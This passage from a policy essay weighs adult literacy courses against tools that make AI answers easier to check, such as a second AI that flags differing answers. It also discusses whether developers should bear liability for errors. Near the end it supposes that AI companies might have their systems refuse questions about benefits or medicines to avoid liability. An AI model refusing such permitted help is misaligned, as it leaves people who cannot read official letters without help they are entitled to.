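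Used this way, the second AI gives people a reason to be suspicious, and they don't need to read well to notice that two answers differ. The woman with the benefit notice would know to ring the benefits office, even if she couldn't tell which summary was right. She could also give the second AI both the notice and the summary and ask it to compare them. This would avoid errors that both systems had picked up from the same websites, though both could still misread the notice.

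### What adult education achieves

Literacy courses for adults usually help only a little. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of functional literacy interventions for adults* (Kindl and Lenhard, 2023) combined 39 studies with control groups and found an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, so the true effect may well be smaller.

A gain of 0.22 standard deviations is about 12 points on the OECD's literacy scale, based on the spread of scores among all adults. It would move someone from 200 to 212 and raise their chance of success on a Level 3 reading task from 19% to about 24%. If every adult at or below Level 1 gained 12 points, the expected success rate for the whole population would rise by only about one percentage point.

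OECD's *What can policy do to support adults with low foundational skills?* recommends intensive teaching over a long period and warns that people can lose what they gain if they don't use it. The recommendation is plausible, but the controlled studies do not confirm it. Kindl and Lenhard found no significant effect of a course's total length, and courses with fewer sessions per week worked better. Weaker learners may be more likely to get intensive courses, which would make these courses look less effective than they are.

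The evidence on numeracy is thinner. *Adult numeracy randomised controlled trials* (Mackay, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) summarises six trials commissioned by England's Department for Education (DfE). Two found significant benefits, one from numeracy courses for families and the other from letters encouraging people to go on to a further mathematics course. The letters improved enrolment rather than skill, and only for learners aged 50 and over. A third trial, of a different teaching method, found a promising but uncertain effect on confidence, and two others found no sign of a benefit. In the sixth, many tutors dropped out, partly because they were anxious about teaching mathematics. Most of the trials were too small to detect a modest effect, so they do not show that the courses failed.

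#### How many people enrol

The people who most need these courses are the least likely to take them. The OECD reports that 27% of adults with low foundational skills took part in any adult learning in the year before the survey, compared with 50% of other adults. Little of this learning covered reading or arithmetic. According to the OECD's *Trends in Adult Learning*, 42% of job-related courses outside formal education last a day or less, and the most common subject is health and safety.

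Only 18% of adults with low skills said they had wanted to take part in training but couldn't, so more training places alone would not solve this. Many people don't think they have a problem, especially if their job requires little reading. The OECD says advertising rarely reaches them and recommends working through people they already trust, such as colleagues and health workers. In Britain, trade unions trained more than 40,000 employees to encourage their colleagues to learn, and the programme helped about 250,000 people a year get training. Among learners who answered surveys, 26% reported better literacy and 13% better numeracy. The government stopped funding the programme in 2021.

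Provision in England falls far short of need. Between 2012 and 2020, adult enrolment fell by 63% in English courses and 62% in mathematics courses, according to Learning and Work Institute's *Evidence review*. The government then ran Multiply, a numeracy programme, from April 2022 to March 2025, according to DfE's *Multiply programme evaluation*. It cost £270 million and helped 210,000 learners with their anxiety about numbers, but the evaluators could not tell whether the learners' skills improved, as Mellor reports in *DfE unable to show whether £270m Multiply programme improved maths*. At 70,000 learners a year, a programme of this size would take about 120 years to reach the 8.5 million adults in England with low literacy or numeracy.

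### How fast a population's skills change

The unadjusted share of adults with low foundational skills fell significantly only in Denmark and Finland, and even there the change took about a decade. Both results may slightly overstate the improvement, because the OECD left people with a language barrier out of the comparison, and Denmark has more of them than any other country in the survey.

Finland and Norway both have strong adult education, but that may not be the main reason for the improvement. In each country, 58% of adults take part in learning each year, compared with an OECD average of about 40%. In Norway, the share with low skills fell significantly only after the adjustment. Generational change probably matters too. Almost 60% of Finns with low skills are over 55, and most of them will be too old for the survey within ten years, so Finland's share could fall again even if no one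 learns to read better.

People are taking up AI much faster. Kelley and colleagues cite research showing that nearly 40% of Americans used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. They also cite Ipsos surveys in which the share of Americans who never use AI tools fell from 26% to 17% between November 2025 and April 2026. Adult education could eventually help many of these people, but it can't prepare most of them before they start relying on AI answers.

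### Helping users or moving the duty

Suppose 1,000 people each get an AI answer and 50 of the answers are wrong. If 28% of people try to check, as in the earlier estimate, and 47% of them succeed, about 43 people accept a wrong answer. The table shows how different remedies would change that number.

| Change | People who accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 43 |
| Adults read as well as Finns do | 41 |
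| Checking becomes a Level 2 task instead of a Level 3 one | 41 |
| Twice as many people try to check | 37 |
| A second AI gives the alarm described above, and everyone who gets it checks | 32 |
| The AI makes half as many errors | 22 |

These figures exclude correct answers that people wrongly reject. Raising adults' reading skills to Finland's level would take decades in most countries, while a company could add an alarm within months.

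The case for raising adults' literacy and numeracy rests mostly on benefits outside AI. Adults with low foundational skills earn about five dollars an hour less than those with medium skills and report worse health, though better teaching would not remove the whole gap. People who read well can also check a chatbot's answer even if it gives no sources, so they depend less on the company choosing to provide them. People who let AI do all their reading and arithmetic may lose skills they already have, a risk the OECD also raises.

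Making answers easier to check would reach every user, including those who would never take a course. A company could test highlights and alarms on people at Level 1 before releasing them, which would cost little compared with a national education programme. But easier checking wouldn't help people who never try to check. Most users get neither the pay nor the feedback that made people more careful in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

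The argument for moving the duty to developers is that they can correct an error once for millions of users, earn money from the product and can measure how often it fails. People who buy a kettle are not usually expected to test its wiring. The EU is moving in this direction with a directive that extends product liability to software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as a missed housing benefit.

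A stricter duty could also harm weak readers. Companies might refuse to answer questions about benefits or medicines to avoid liability, leaving people who can't follow an official letter without help. And developers can't prevent every error, since an answer may depend on facts the user left out.

Some of the duty could fall on the institutions whose documents people are trying to understand. A benefits office could write its notices in plain language and add a short summary that a caseworker has checked. It could also print the 15% on the woman's notice so she wouldn't have to calculate it.
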